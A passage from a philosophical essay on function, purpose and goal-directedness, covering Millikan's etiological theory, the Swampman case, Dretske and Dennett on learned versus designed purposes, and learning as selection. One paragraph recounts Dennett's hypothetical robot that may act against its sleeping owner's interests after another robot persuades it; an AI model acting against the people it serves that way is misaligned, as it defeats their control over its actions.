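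Godfrey-Smith thinks that the requirements of a lineage and selection deal effectively with Boorse's examples. But these requirements still let in some cases that critics find implausible. The Routledge Encyclopedia mentions *segregation distorters*, genes that get themselves into more than their fair share of an animal's eggs or sperm. This makes them spread, even when they harm the animal. In 1991 Bedau imagined a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection, and he thought nothing in that world would have a function.

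Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, excludes both of these by requiring that the trait helped an organism's ancestors to survive and reproduce, either directly or through their relatives. Millikan's more general definition has no such limit. A defender could say that distorting inheritance is a function of the gene, though not one that serves the animal, but a similar claim about the crystals is harder to accept. Millikan's requirements therefore exclude self-maintaining equilibria, but not everything lifeless.

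### How a thing can fail

Wright's condition (b) seems to require that an item actually perform its function, which makes it hard to see how anything could malfunction. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) treats this as the main reason to look to an item's history. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but it belongs to the same family as healthy hearts and shares their function, because earlier hearts pumped and their pumping helps to explain why this heart exists.

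Similarity is not enough to put a broken item in the right category. Millikan points out that a piece of driftwood does not become an oar by looking like one. Close similarity to earlier items is also unnecessary, since a device built on an entirely new principle can still be a can opener even if it doesn't work.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that Cummins can account for malfunction too. If most hearts pump, and their pumping helps to explain what the body can do, then a heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning by comparison with the others. This is a fair defence in ordinary cases, but Millikan notes that failure can be typical. Perhaps most mating displays attract no mate, yet attracting a mate is still their function. Comparison with the typical display would miss this function, but selection history identifies it, because the few displays that attracted a mate are the ones that led to offspring.

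A similar problem arises for theories that define a purpose by what a system tends to do under normal conditions. A mouse tends to escape from cats, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide. A theorist might define normal conditions as those that mice are usually in. Millikan imagines that someone throws every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. Normal conditions for mice would then be those of outer space, and Amos's main remaining disposition under them would be to explode. She concludes that normal conditions have to include something about the past, such as the conditions in which escaping helped earlier mice to survive.

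This argument is convincing for systems that can fail. It also explains why the ball glued halfway up the bowl has not failed at anything. Balls have no history of existing because they reached the bottom, so this ball has no standard to fall short of.

### From functions to goals

Millikan offers her definition as a theory of both function and purpose, so it applies to behaviour as well as to hearts and can openers. She uses it to criticise Wright's formula for goals. Wright began with successful behaviour, then loosened the formula to cover failures by requiring only that the behaviour *tend* to bring about the goal. Millikan asks how strong this tendency must be, and sees no answer that isn't arbitrary. She starts instead with verbs of trying, such as "flee", "stalk" and "hunt". In her view, a movement counts as fleeing because of its purpose, whether or not the animal gets away.

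Millikan's requirement explains why a cat crouching at an empty mousehole is hunting. It is hunting because cats that crouched at mouseholes in the past sometimes caught mice, ate them, and left kittens that behaved the same way. How often crouching succeeds now doesn't matter. If every mouse in the district had died the day before, crouching would no longer have any tendency to result in a catch, but it would still be hunting.

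Millikan's theory doesn't distinguish between having a function and pursuing a goal. Blinking has the function of protecting the eye, and a heartbeat has the function of moving blood, so both have purposes in Millikan's sense. But Wright thought that blinking has no goal, and people don't usually describe a heart as trying to reach anything. A movement that an animal performs once, in a fixed way, can have a proper function just as a long chase with many changes of direction can.

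Plasticity and persistence might supply the missing distinction. Behaviour would then be goal-directed if it has a proper function and the animal can reach the outcome by different routes and after disturbances. Blinking would not be goal-directed even though it has a function, and neither would the ball, which has plasticity and persistence but no function. Millikan does not propose this view. She holds that the right history is sufficient for purpose, and that present dispositions are good evidence of it but not necessary.

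### The cost in generality

Wright meant his formula to cover everything with a function, whatever process had put it there. Godfrey-Smith points out that the lineage requirement narrows this range. His example comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of learning, in which an animal's brain starts to use an inner state to control a movement because of what that state indicates about the world. This fits Wright's formula, since the state controls the movement because of something it does. But this can happen just once, in one animal, and then it is hard to find a lineage of earlier states from which the brain copied this one.

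On Millikan's theory, the useful ripple in Wright's conveyor belt also has no direct proper function, because it is not a copy of anything. She might still say that it has a derived function, which comes from the purposes of the engineers who left it in place, but an inner state that an animal acquires by learning has no engineers whose purposes could give it a function.

Godfrey-Smith accepts this consequence, at least for biology, because without the requirement the small rock in the stream is again a counterexample. But we can rule out the small rock without requiring copies. Nothing selected it over another rock that would have held up the larger one less well, whereas the engineers chose to keep the ripple when they could have removed it. Perhaps selection among alternatives is what matters, and copying is only the usual way for selection to have lasting effects.

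When the selection happened also matters. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs were selected for flight, but flight is not the function of a penguin's flippers. Godfrey-Smith therefore defines a trait's functions as the effects for which selection has recently kept it in the population. This correction seems sensible, though the Routledge Encyclopedia points out that it is hard to say how recent the selection must be.

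### Swampman

If functions and goals depend on history, a perfect copy of a person could lack them. Boorse used a case of this kind in 1976, and Millikan discussed an accidental double in her 1984 book. The best-known version is from a 1987 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson. In it, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, the Swampman, who moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles.

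Davidson used the story to discuss meaning and thought, and he concluded that the Swampman has no thoughts, because he has never had contact with the things he seems to think about. The story can also be used to argue that goals do not require a selection history, since the Swampman has none. If he set off for Davidson's house and found a fallen tree across the path, he would walk round it, and if someone locked the front door, he would try the back. Davidson would have done the same, through the same brain processes, and Davidson would have been trying to get home. It seems arbitrary to deny that the Swampman is trying to get there too.

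Millikan replied in 1989 that the double is like fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means have mistaken fool's gold for gold, but its underlying nature is different. She thinks the double likewise shows the outward marks of purpose without having a purpose. In the real world these marks are completely reliable, because nothing so complex and well organised has ever appeared without a history of the right kind. But they are not what makes something purposeful, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but not what makes something an acid.

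This reply defeats the claim that the Swampman *obviously* refutes her theory, since first impressions about an imaginary case don't settle what purposes are. But it does not show that history is the underlying nature of purpose, the way atomic number is the underlying nature of gold. A critic could use the same analogy to argue that the underlying nature is the present organisation of the brain, and that history is merely how such organisation usually arises.

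*On Swampkinds* (1996) extends the argument with the idea of a *real kind*, a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that studying some is a reliable way to learn about the others. Dissecting one frog teaches a student about other frogs because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and live under similar selection pressures. Humans form a real kind for the same reason. The Swampman and Davidson also form a real kind, because they have the same inner structure. But there is no single reason why the Swampman resembles humans in general. He probably salivates when he sees food, as most humans do, but only because he is exactly like Davidson. Millikan concludes that human psychology is not a science of the Swampman. She also concludes that nothing makes his organs work properly or improperly, and writes that if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, "that is as much its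 function as thinking."

The argument succeeds for biological functions. The Swampman's heart isn't supposed to do anything in the sense that a human heart is supposed to pump, though he would die if it stopped. The argument is weaker for goals. Homing torpedoes are goal-directed without being human, so the Swampman's not being human doesn't imply that he isn't trying to get home. Millikan would have to show that goal-directed systems form a real kind whose members are alike because of their histories, but torpedoes, bacteria and people have very different histories.

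Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts Millikan's point about real kinds but uses the Swampman in an argument that her point doesn't affect. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and the Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories study abilities such as memory and navigation, and explain them by inner states that represent the world. Richmond sees no way in which the second laboratory would do worse. He infers that such explanations don't depend on selection history, much as scientists infer that an animal doesn't use a part of its brain for a task if it performs the task equally well, and in the same way, without that part.

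Some theorists count learning as a kind of selection and say that the Swampman soon acquires a selection history by learning. Richmond replies that scientists could study him in the laboratory before he does. Richmond's conclusion concerns explanations of how a brain does something, and he allows that selection history matters to other questions, such as how the brain evolved.

The same thought experiment can be applied to goals. Scientists who watched the Swampman go round the fallen tree could find the processes in him that represent the house and compare possible routes. They could then predict what he would do if someone blocked the path again. The explanation "he went that way because it leads to the house" would be as useful for him as for Davidson. He would also satisfy Wright's formula for goals, as would any animal formed by chance that could compare routes. This is good evidence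 that a system able to compare outcomes can have goals without a selection history, even if its organs have no functions.

Millikan also argues that the Swampman's dispositions are not enough to decide what his states refer to. Suppose he sees Davidson's sister-in-law Elise in the garden, takes her for Davidson's wife and walks over to her. To call this a mistake, we have to say that he was looking for the wife and not for anyone who looks like her. But he is presently disposed to walk towards either woman, and he would also walk towards a perfect lookalike from Australia if she moved to Berkeley. Millikan challenges her opponents to say which of the countless possible situations help decide what his states refer to, and why.

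The Swampman would correct himself if someone told him who Elise was, and one could take this correction as the standard. But it is another disposition that depends on the circumstances, since a sufficiently good deception would prevent him from ever correcting himself. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) describes a similar problem in theories that explain what mental states represent by functions defined without reference to history. If the functions depend on the animal's actual circumstances, its visual states stop representing anything when someone blindfolds it. If they depend instead on what would happen under standard conditions, Hundertmark argues, the best account of those conditions refers to past design or selection.

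These arguments show that it is hard to say exactly what the Swampman wants without referring to a past he doesn't have, but they don't show that he wants nothing. There may be no fact about whether he wants Davidson's wife or anyone indistinguishable from her, but he is clearly trying to reach the house and not the swamp. According to The Brains Blog's *Swampman*, the philosopher Bill Lycan wanted to banish the Swampman from the literature because people's intuitions about him differ. These intuitions may differ less if one asks separately whether his heart has a function and whether he has a goal.

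### Whether history makes a difference now

Hundertmark cites several philosophers who make the more general objection that basing the content of mental states on history leaves that content unable to cause or explain anything. Applied to goals, the argument is that Davidson and the Swampman would take the same path home and get round the same fallen tree, although only Davidson has a selection history, so the history makes no difference to what they do. If having a goal consists in having such a history, then having a goal makes no difference either.

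One reply is that selection history is among the causes of present behaviour. Rabbits run from foxes today because of how their nerves connect, and their nerves connect this way because earlier rabbits with such connections escaped. An earlier cause is still a cause when it acts through a later one. Lightning could have produced the same nerves by accident, but this does not show that selection did not produce them. Similarly, a candle can be the cause of a house fire even if a faulty wire could have started it.

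This reply refutes the claim that history does nothing, but the critic can still say that, given the present state of the rabbit's nerves and muscles, its past makes no further difference to what it will do next. That is true, and an etiological account has to accept it. Davidson compared mental states with sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it hurts because of the state of the skin, so an identical burn from a lamp would hurt just as much.

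Critics sometimes assume that a function must be a present, active cause to be real. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions* (1987), identify this assumption in the view that functions do not exist. Millikan can reject it because proper functions answer a different question. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes explaining why a part is there from explaining how it contributes to what the whole system can do. The first explanation requires the part's history, while Cummins's kind of function is suited to the second. The two are easy to confuse because a statement such as "the kidney's function is to remove waste" can serve either purpose.

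This answer works better for kidneys than for goals. When someone says that Davidson turned left because he was trying to get home, they usually mean that something in him at that moment made him turn left. If his goal consisted entirely in his history, this explanation would be misleading. A historical account of goals therefore has to be combined with an account of the present mechanism, which explains the turn.

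Whether behaviour has gone wrong still depends on history. A faulty thermostat's wiring explains why it holds a room at 35 degrees, and would explain this equally well if lightning had assembled the thermostat in a swamp. But 35 degrees is the wrong temperature because people made the thermostat to keep rooms comfortable, as earlier thermostats had done, and the wiring alone would not make that temperature wrong.

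## Dretske and Dennett on learned purposes and makers' purposes

A thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees fails to do what its makers wanted, but it isn't obvious that it fails at anything it was trying to do. Between 1985 and 1999, the American philosophers Fred Dretske and Daniel Dennett disagreed about whether it matters that a system's purpose comes from its maker. Dretske held that a system acts for its own purposes only if it learned the behaviour itself. Dennett answered that all purposes, even human ones, come from a maker of some kind and are no less real for that.

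### How a meaning can explain a movement

In a 1985 address, "Machines and the Mental", Dretske argued that a computer could not have a mind unless its symbols meant something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who use it. His book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) sets out what that would take. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Similarly, a brain state could mean that food is near and also move an animal's legs, without its meaning affecting the movement. Dretske thought that in purposeful action "the thinking must explain the doing", as he wrote in a 1999 paper that Bauer (2007) quotes in *Normativity without Artifice*.

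His solution relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which explains why the heater comes on when it does. The *structuring cause* is the work of wiring the thermostat to the heater, which explains why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine.

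Dretske thought a behaviour was the whole process in which an inner state causes a movement, and that reasons explain why the process has its structure. A neuroscientist who traces the nerve signals that move a bird's beak has found the triggering cause of a peck. The bird's reasons explain why those signals came to move the beak. Dretske's view is one way to combine a historical account of goals with an account of the present mechanism.

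### The bird that learns to eat red pellets

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states Dretske's theory as three conditions. Outputs of type B are actions only if

(1) inner states of some type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment,

(2) the system learns to produce B when it is in R, and

(3) it learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Here E is the presence of a red pellet, R is a state of the bird's visual system, and B is pecking and eating. At first the bird pecks at various things as it explores. Red pellets taste good, so a connection forms in its brain between R and pecking, and from then on it pecks when it sees a red pellet.

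Condition (3) is the one that gives meaning a role. Suppose that 100 red pellets and 100 bitter green ones lie on the ground, and that the bird enters R when it sees 95 of the red ones and 5 of the green ones. If it pecks whenever it is in R, 95 of its 100 pecks get it something that tastes good. If it entered R at the sight of half the pellets of each colour, only 50 pecks in 100 would, which is no better than pecking at random. Reward would then strengthen the connection from R no more than a connection from any other state. So the connection exists because R goes with red pellets. (Dretske's own standard was stricter. As Ludwig explains it, R *indicates* a red pellet only if, under the fixed background conditions, the probability of a red pellet when R occurs is one.)

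Dretske says that once R controls pecking because of what it indicates, R has the function of indicating red pellets, and he calls such a state a belief. The belief can be false. If someone drops a red bead and the bird enters R and pecks at it, R has misrepresented the bead as food. Dretske also identifies a basic desire for a result with a tendency to form connections that lead to that result. The bird wants the taste because its brain comes to repeat pecks that produce it.

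### Thermostats, flowers and moths

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends in the cold and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The strip's shape is correlated with the temperature, so the thermostat meets condition (1), but it never learned to turn on the heating. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because the strip bends in the cold. The correlation helps to explain the connection only because the engineer knew about it, so the thought that explains what the thermostat does is the engineer's.

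Dretske's other example is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower. Its flowers turn paler in midsummer, around when the hummingbirds that pollinate it leave and hawkmoths, which prefer pale flowers, take over. The plant must have some inner state correlated with the season. Botanists say that it changes colour in order to attract pollinators. Dretske disagreed, arguing in a passage Bauer quotes that the plants would change colour "whether or not their behavior succeeded in attracting pollinators."

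As it stands, this argument would also exclude the bird. A trained bird pecks at the next red pellet whether or not it turns out to taste good, as the red bead shows. Its pecking depends on past success, because it would not peck at red pellets now if they had always been bitter. But the gilia's change of colour presumably depends on past success too, since natural selection would have had no advantage to act on if pale flowers had never attracted a moth. The difference is that the bird's pecking depends on its own past successes, while the gilia's colour change depends on those of its ancestors.

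Dretske thought this difference was decisive because, like Cummins and Sober, he denied that natural selection explains why an individual has its traits. In *Explaining Behavior* he applies this view to moths that dodge when they hear a bat, but Millikan's side can give the same answer as for rabbits that run from foxes.

Dretske could give a better reason, which doesn't depend on that dispute. Only learning lets the results of an individual's behaviour change what that individual does. The bird stops eating red pellets when they turn bitter, but each gilia goes on changing colour every summer until it dies, even if pale flowers have stopped attracting moths.

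### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

Ludwig objects that R acquires the function of indicating red pellets only when it comes to control pecking, so the function can't explain why it came to do so. The earlier correlation explains that. If a belief is a state with such a function, it arrives too late to be the structuring cause. This is a serious objection to Dretske's claim that the *content* of a belief explains behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the bird has a purpose, because the good taste of earlier pellets still explains why the bird pecks now, whether or not the state in between counts as a belief.

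Ludwig's other main objection is that the theory covers too little behaviour. A man who believes someone has insulted him may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Learning never connected this belief to one movement the way it connected R to pecking. Dretske could reply that learning gives a state a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on the animal's other states, but Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could set up such a role. That doubt looks weaker today, because Butlin describes programs that learn what their actions lead to and then calculate which action to take, so one learned state contributes to many different actions.

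Like the Swampman, a person who had existed for only five minutes would have no history of learning. Ludwig finds it obvious that we could still explain that person's behaviour by reasons, whereas Butlin holds that the Swampman would not be an agent straight away. But someone who can work out a route home seems to have a goal already, so Dretske's conditions are more convincing as a way for simple systems to have purposes than as a requirement on every system.

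### What a designer can install

Dretske applied the theory to machines in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). The argument can be illustrated with a mechanical bird. Its camera enters state R in front of red pellets, and a wire from the camera then makes it peck. It behaves exactly like the real bird, but R controls the pecking because a designer knew what R indicates and wanted a machine that picks up red pellets. The pecking therefore serves the designer's purpose. Intelligent action needs inner states that control behaviour because of what they mean to the system itself, and on Dretske's theory only the system's own learning can bring that about. According to Butlin, Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning.

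This is plausible for the mechanical bird, but the general conclusion doesn't follow, because people can build machines that learn. Butlin finds the conclusion surprising for this reason, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in *connectionist* systems, as neural networks were often called at the time. The designer of such a network decides how its weights are updated, but not their final values. If the mechanical bird had a network instead of a wire, and came to peck at red pellets because earlier pecks had been rewarded, it would seem to meet all three conditions.

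Dretske could reply that such a machine is artificial in its body but not in its intelligence, which it got from its own experience. His conclusion would then be safe, but it would no longer rule out intelligent machines. It would mean only that nobody can install intelligence ready-made. (Butlin thinks that trained networks in fact meet Dretske's conditions too easily, and adds a further condition on how the training works.)

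McNamara (1993), in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, questions how much even this narrower conclusion rules out. On Dretske's theory, a state needs a history to represent something, but not to exist, so an inner state that a system already has can later become a representation. McNamara therefore suggests that engineers could load a machine in advance with states "destined" to acquire particular meanings, and to control its behaviour because of those meanings, once it starts to interact with the world.

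Suppose the engineers give the mechanical bird both R and a connection from R to pecking, but make the connection fade unless pecking brings a reward. On the first morning, the bird pecks only because they built it to. By the evening, the connection is still there partly because pecking has brought rewards. It resembles the useful ripple in Wright's conveyor belt, except that the machine's own results, rather than the engineers, keep the connection in place. McNamara's suggestion seems right, and Dretske can accept it without giving up his theory, because the real bird's visual state also existed before it had any connection to pecking. But the suggestion makes the distinction between installed and learned purposes look very small. The engineers predicted everything that happened that day, and it is hard to see why events that went exactly as they planned should turn their purpose into the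 machine's.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett thought there was no such line. He explains the usual view in Philosophy Now's *Minds and Machines*. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a map of Dublin is about the city's streets. Many people think that a map has only *derived* intentionality, which it owes to the people who make and read it, whereas thoughts have *original* intentionality. They tend to say something similar about purposes, for example that a corkscrew gets its purpose from people, who want bottles open.

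Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) tests this view with a thought experiment. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century arranges to sleep for about 400 years in a refrigerated capsule, which will need energy and protection throughout. The owner could fix the capsule in a well-chosen spot, like a plant, but then it could not move if the spot became dangerous. So the owner builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid harm.

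Other sleepers have had the same idea, and their robots may compete with this one for energy or offer to cooperate with it. The owner cannot foresee all this and will not be awake to give orders, so the robot has to work out intermediate goals for itself from its situation. It may spend a century on a project the owner never imagined. It may even act against the owner's interests, for instance if another robot persuades it to serve a different cause.

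Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived purposes must say that all the robot's purposes are derived, however independent it becomes, because it exists only to keep its owner alive. Dennett then points out that, according to biology, we are in much the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't react quickly to events, but a body with a brain can, and genes that built such bodies got copied more often. If the robot has no real purposes because its purposes are derived, then we have none either. But people do have real purposes, so being derived can't be what stops the robot's purposes from being real.

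In passages quoted in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006), Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived too, and that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that many philosophers simply dismissed the suggestion, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

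The same essay describes a coin detector, the "two-bitser", in an American drinks machine. It accepts quarters, and if it accepts a worthless slug of the same size and weight, it makes a mistake. Then someone moves the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboas trigger the detector just as quarters do. If its new owners chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting one is no longer a mistake, although nothing inside the detector has changed. Dennett thinks animals' inner states get their meaning in the same way, from what selection has kept them for, and that there is no deeper fact about what they mean.

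### Whether our purposes derive from genes

One weakness in the parallel is that the sleeping owner wants something and genes don't. Dennett himself puts the genes' "interests" in quotation marks, though he also describes the intentionality of natural selection as real, which Nanay says would scandalise most biologists. If genes want nothing, our purposes can't be borrowed from theirs, but this hardly helps to show that the robot has no purposes of its own. If a process with no purposes can produce creatures that really have them, a robot doesn't obviously lack them just because its maker had purposes.

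Nanay objects that a thing isn't derived from something external just because it is partly explained by it. A shirt may be white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour is derived from the owner's care. This is a fair point about the word "derived", and it counts against the usual view as much as against Dennett's, since someone must now say what else derivation requires in the robot's case.

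Nanay answers that a programmer's design is enough to determine what a program is for, but natural selection is not enough to determine what a mind or a heart is for. Before we can attribute the function of ancestral hearts to a present one, we have to classify them as the same kind of part, and Nanay argues that we can do this only by their function. Common descent is not enough, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. Requiring recent ancestors doesn't help, in Nanay's view, because how far back we may go depends on when the function changed.

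Godfrey-Smith's appeal to recent selection seems to avoid the circularity. We can take all the limbs that descend from that foreleg and ask which effects kept the limb in the eagle's population over, say, the last few thousand generations. The answer is flight, and we can reach it without first classifying the limb as a wing. The choice of period is rough, but it doesn't depend on that classification either.

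### Dretske's best answer

Dretske's theory gives him a stronger reply, because its conditions require the individual to have learned the behaviour and don't mention derivation. If a robot spent 400 years learning where to find energy and which other robots to trust, its learned behaviour would meet these conditions and would be its own, even though someone built the robot. Behaviour wired in by its owner would not meet them, and neither would a human blink. The argument that derivation disqualifies us if it disqualifies the robot therefore doesn't count against this position, but it does count against the unqualified 1993 conclusion that nothing artificial can be intelligent.

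Dennett asked why learning should be special, since evolution and design can also produce inner states that match the world and lead to suitable behaviour. Butlin rightly finds it unsatisfying to answer that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, since this only restates the verdict. He suggests that learning makes a system *autonomous*, meaning that the system depends less on the information that went into its original design. For example, a bird can learn to eat red pellets even if none of its ancestors ever saw one.

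In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, Dennett (1994) describes Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building. Motors stuck out at Cog's elbows, and the team wanted it to learn to keep them from bumping into things. The team could often copy anything useful that Cog learned into the starting design of the next model, Cog-II. On Dretske's theory, Cog would protect its elbows for reasons of its own, but Cog-II would not, even though it had the same connections and made the same movements.

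Dennett uses the term *origin chauvinism* for the belief that a difference in origin makes otherwise indistinguishable things differ in value or in some mysterious inner respect. He allows that a long infancy may be the only practical way to design something as complicated as a conscious robot. The charge isn't quite fair to Dretske, who gives a definite reason why origin matters. Cog's own bumps explain what Cog does, and Cog-II never had any. But Cog-II would still have a selection history, because the team copied the connection for what it did, and on Millikan's theory the connection's function would be to protect the elbows. It seems better to say that both robots are trying to protect their elbows, but only Cog learned from its own experience why it should.

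Dretske's theory also has to explain where the rewards come from. The bird learned to peck at red pellets, but it did not learn to like their taste, and Cog's team decided in advance which signals would count as alarms, much as companies now choose the rewards for the AI systems they train. If everything a maker builds in serves only the maker's reasons, then a learning machine works out its own means to someone else's ends. Dretske could say that the bird is different because its genes have no reasons, so its ends cannot belong to anyone else. But then the bird differs from the machine because no mind was involved in making it, and learning no longer explains the difference. Sheepdogs are also a counterexample to this. For centuries, breeders have chosen dogs that were keen to herd, for reasons of their own, but the dog that wants to get at the sheep is surely acting on its own desire, not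 the breeder's.

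## Whether learning and mere persistence count as selection

A bird learning to eat red pellets pecks more often in the ways that bring it food and gradually stops pecking in other ways. This resembles natural selection within a single lifetime. If it is selection, an etiological account can attribute a purpose to the learned pecking, just as it does to a rabbit's inherited tendency to run from foxes. But if selection is defined loosely enough, a river that carries away light pebbles and leaves heavy ones also counts as selecting, and things that merely settle or persist might then have purposes too.

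The philosopher of biology David Hull wrote in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* that an analysis of selection must cover biological evolution, the immune system and cultural learning, "but not lead balls rolling down inclined planes".

### Hull's definition

Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, looked for a definition that would fit evolution, immunity and learning without fitting everything. They define selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with an environment, in which the interaction makes some items replicate more than others. In the immune system, for example, antibody-producing cells vary in which viruses their antibodies fit. When a virus enters the body, the cells whose antibodies fit it multiply and the rest do not. A lead ball on a slope does not replicate, so it does not undergo selection under this definition.

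Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, uses this definition to ask which kinds of learning are selection, but allows the copying to be less exact than the word "replication" suggests. On her version, B is a copy or descendant of A only if

(1) A and B are alike in some respects,

(2) A is a cause of B's existence, and

(3) B would not be like this in at least some of these respects if A had not been.

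These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The food someone ate last week may have given them the energy to get similar food this week, which satisfies all three, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

Kingsbury gives the example of a beach where waves grind soft rocks into sand and leave the hard ones. She calls this *sorting*, and it fails the definition. It happens once, and the surviving rocks have no descendants, so nobody would say their hardness is *for* withstanding the waves. If rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and harder rocks had more offspring because they lasted longer, hardness would have a function.

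### Pigeons, tomatoes and the capital of France

*Operant conditioning*, in which rewards make a behaviour more frequent, is the kind of learning that looks most like selection. A pigeon in a box scratches the floor, pecks at various things and occasionally hits a button that releases food. Over time it pecks the button more and does the other things less. Kingsbury thinks this may well be selection, with pecks as the items that multiply.

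It is less clear that one peck is a copy of another. Today's peck and yesterday's seem to share a cause in the pigeon's brain without one producing the other, like two red blood cells from the same bone marrow. Kingsbury answers that hearts don't directly produce other hearts either, yet they are the standard example of things with functions. But the genes that build hearts are copied from earlier genes, whereas the pigeon's brain may contain only a single connection that persists and grows stronger.

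Human trial and error raises a similar difficulty. Kingsbury imagines a gardener who spends five years finding out how to grow good tomatoes. Variety A does better than variety B in untreated soil, so the gardener drops B and tries A in more acid and less acid soil. More acid soil works better, and adding nutrients to it works better still. Only promising hypotheses lead to modified versions. But the final hypothesis has no descendants, because it works and the gardener has no reason to modify it. It survives without reproducing, as a hard rock does. One could instead count the yearly plantings as the items that reproduce, and Kingsbury allows that some trial-and-error learning may be selection on such a reading, though she shows that the example has to be chosen carefully.

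Other learning doesn't fit the selection model at all. Someone can read that Paris is the capital of France, and soon forget the typeface and the sentence's position on the page, without considering London or any other rival to Paris. Kingsbury also doubts that infants acquire concepts by selection. Some psychologists call their theories of concept acquisition selectional because they think infants start with many ready-made mental structures and experience determines which ones remain. But on these theories the structures don't multiply, so the process looks like sorting.

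These verdicts matter most for *teleosemantics*, the theories on which a mental state is about something because of its function. Natural selection can't have directly given anyone a belief about protons, since protons played no part in our ancestors' thinking. The philosopher David Papineau therefore proposed that learned beliefs get their functions from learning, which he regarded as another kind of selection. If Kingsbury is right, this proposal leaves out most of what people learn from books and from one another.

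Giving functions only to concepts and letting beliefs inherit them doesn't help either, because a whole can lack a function even when its parts have them. Kingsbury imagines parts of several devices coming together by accident to form something that opens cans. The blade is for cutting and the handle is for turning, but the whole object has no function.

The same limit applies to goals. A traveller who reads that the last train leaves at ten and runs to the station is running in order to catch the train, yet no reward selected the belief about the departure time over other beliefs. So selection during learning can't be the only way a person's new behaviour gets a goal, even if it is how a pigeon's does.

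### Garson's selection without copies

Justin Garson instead takes the difficulty of finding copies in the pigeon case as a reason to think that functions may not require them. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) defines a trait's function as whatever it did that helped it reproduce more, or last longer, than its alternatives in a population. The condition about lasting longer covers *differential persistence*, in which some items outlast others because of a difference between them, without any copying, so the definition drops Millikan's requirement of a lineage.

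Garson argues that the usual reasons for basing functions on natural selection apply equally to differential persistence. A history of natural selection distinguishes a trait's function from its lucky side effects, explains why the trait is there, and allows for the trait to malfunction. If one connection in the brain has outlasted another because of something it did, that history does all of this too, so it seems arbitrary to require copying as well.

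His main example is the selection of *synapses*, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another or to muscles. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one does, because the synapses compete and the others withdraw.

A better-known case comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. When experimenters covered one of a kitten's eyes from birth, after a few months most cells in the visual part of its brain responded only to the open eye, even after the cover came off. Kittens with both eyes covered kept cells that responded to both, so lack of use alone can't explain the change. The experimenters inferred that active synapses from the open eye drive out those from the covered one. On Garson's theory, the surviving synapses acquire the function of passing on visual information because doing so made them outlast the others.

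Not every change in the brain counts as selection. Under *Hebb's rule*, the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one often activates the other. Garson thinks this strengthening alone creates no new function, because the connection didn't outcompete anything. The distinction between strengthening and selection also matters for artificial networks, where training changes connections without copying them.

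Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply the theory to learning from reward. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One nerve cell responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third cell that makes the rat eat. Only eating red things brings food, so the brain keeps the synapse from the "red" cell and eliminates the other. Garson and Papineau suggest that dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells release after an unexpected reward, strengthens the synapses that led to the reward. This is a plausible mechanism for how Dretske's bird learns to eat red pellets.

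A successful synapse may help its nerve cell grow new ones, but Garson and Papineau do not count this as reproduction. They compare the synapse to a first child who brings a woman so much joy that she has a second. The first child is a cause of the second, but not its parent.

A theory can also give learned behaviour a function without dropping the copying requirement. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors ever had to match. The colour still has the function of hiding the chameleon, which Millikan calls a derived function, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to match backgrounds. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, points out that Garson concedes that such functions might cover new traits. Garson objects that this is a roundabout way to explain what a synapse is for when the synapse's own history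 already explains it. That seems right about the rat, but derived functions are still needed for learning without competition. Garson and Papineau use them for a dog that comes to expect food when it hears a bell.

### Rocks on a beach and balls on a tray

If selection doesn't require copying, Kingsbury's rocks become a problem again. The hard ones outlast the soft ones because they are hard, so the function of their hardness would seem to be withstanding the waves. Garson answers that selection takes place only within a *population*, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. One synapse's success drives out another, but scattered rocks on a beach are not a population, because each erodes at the same rate whatever happens to the rock a few metres away.

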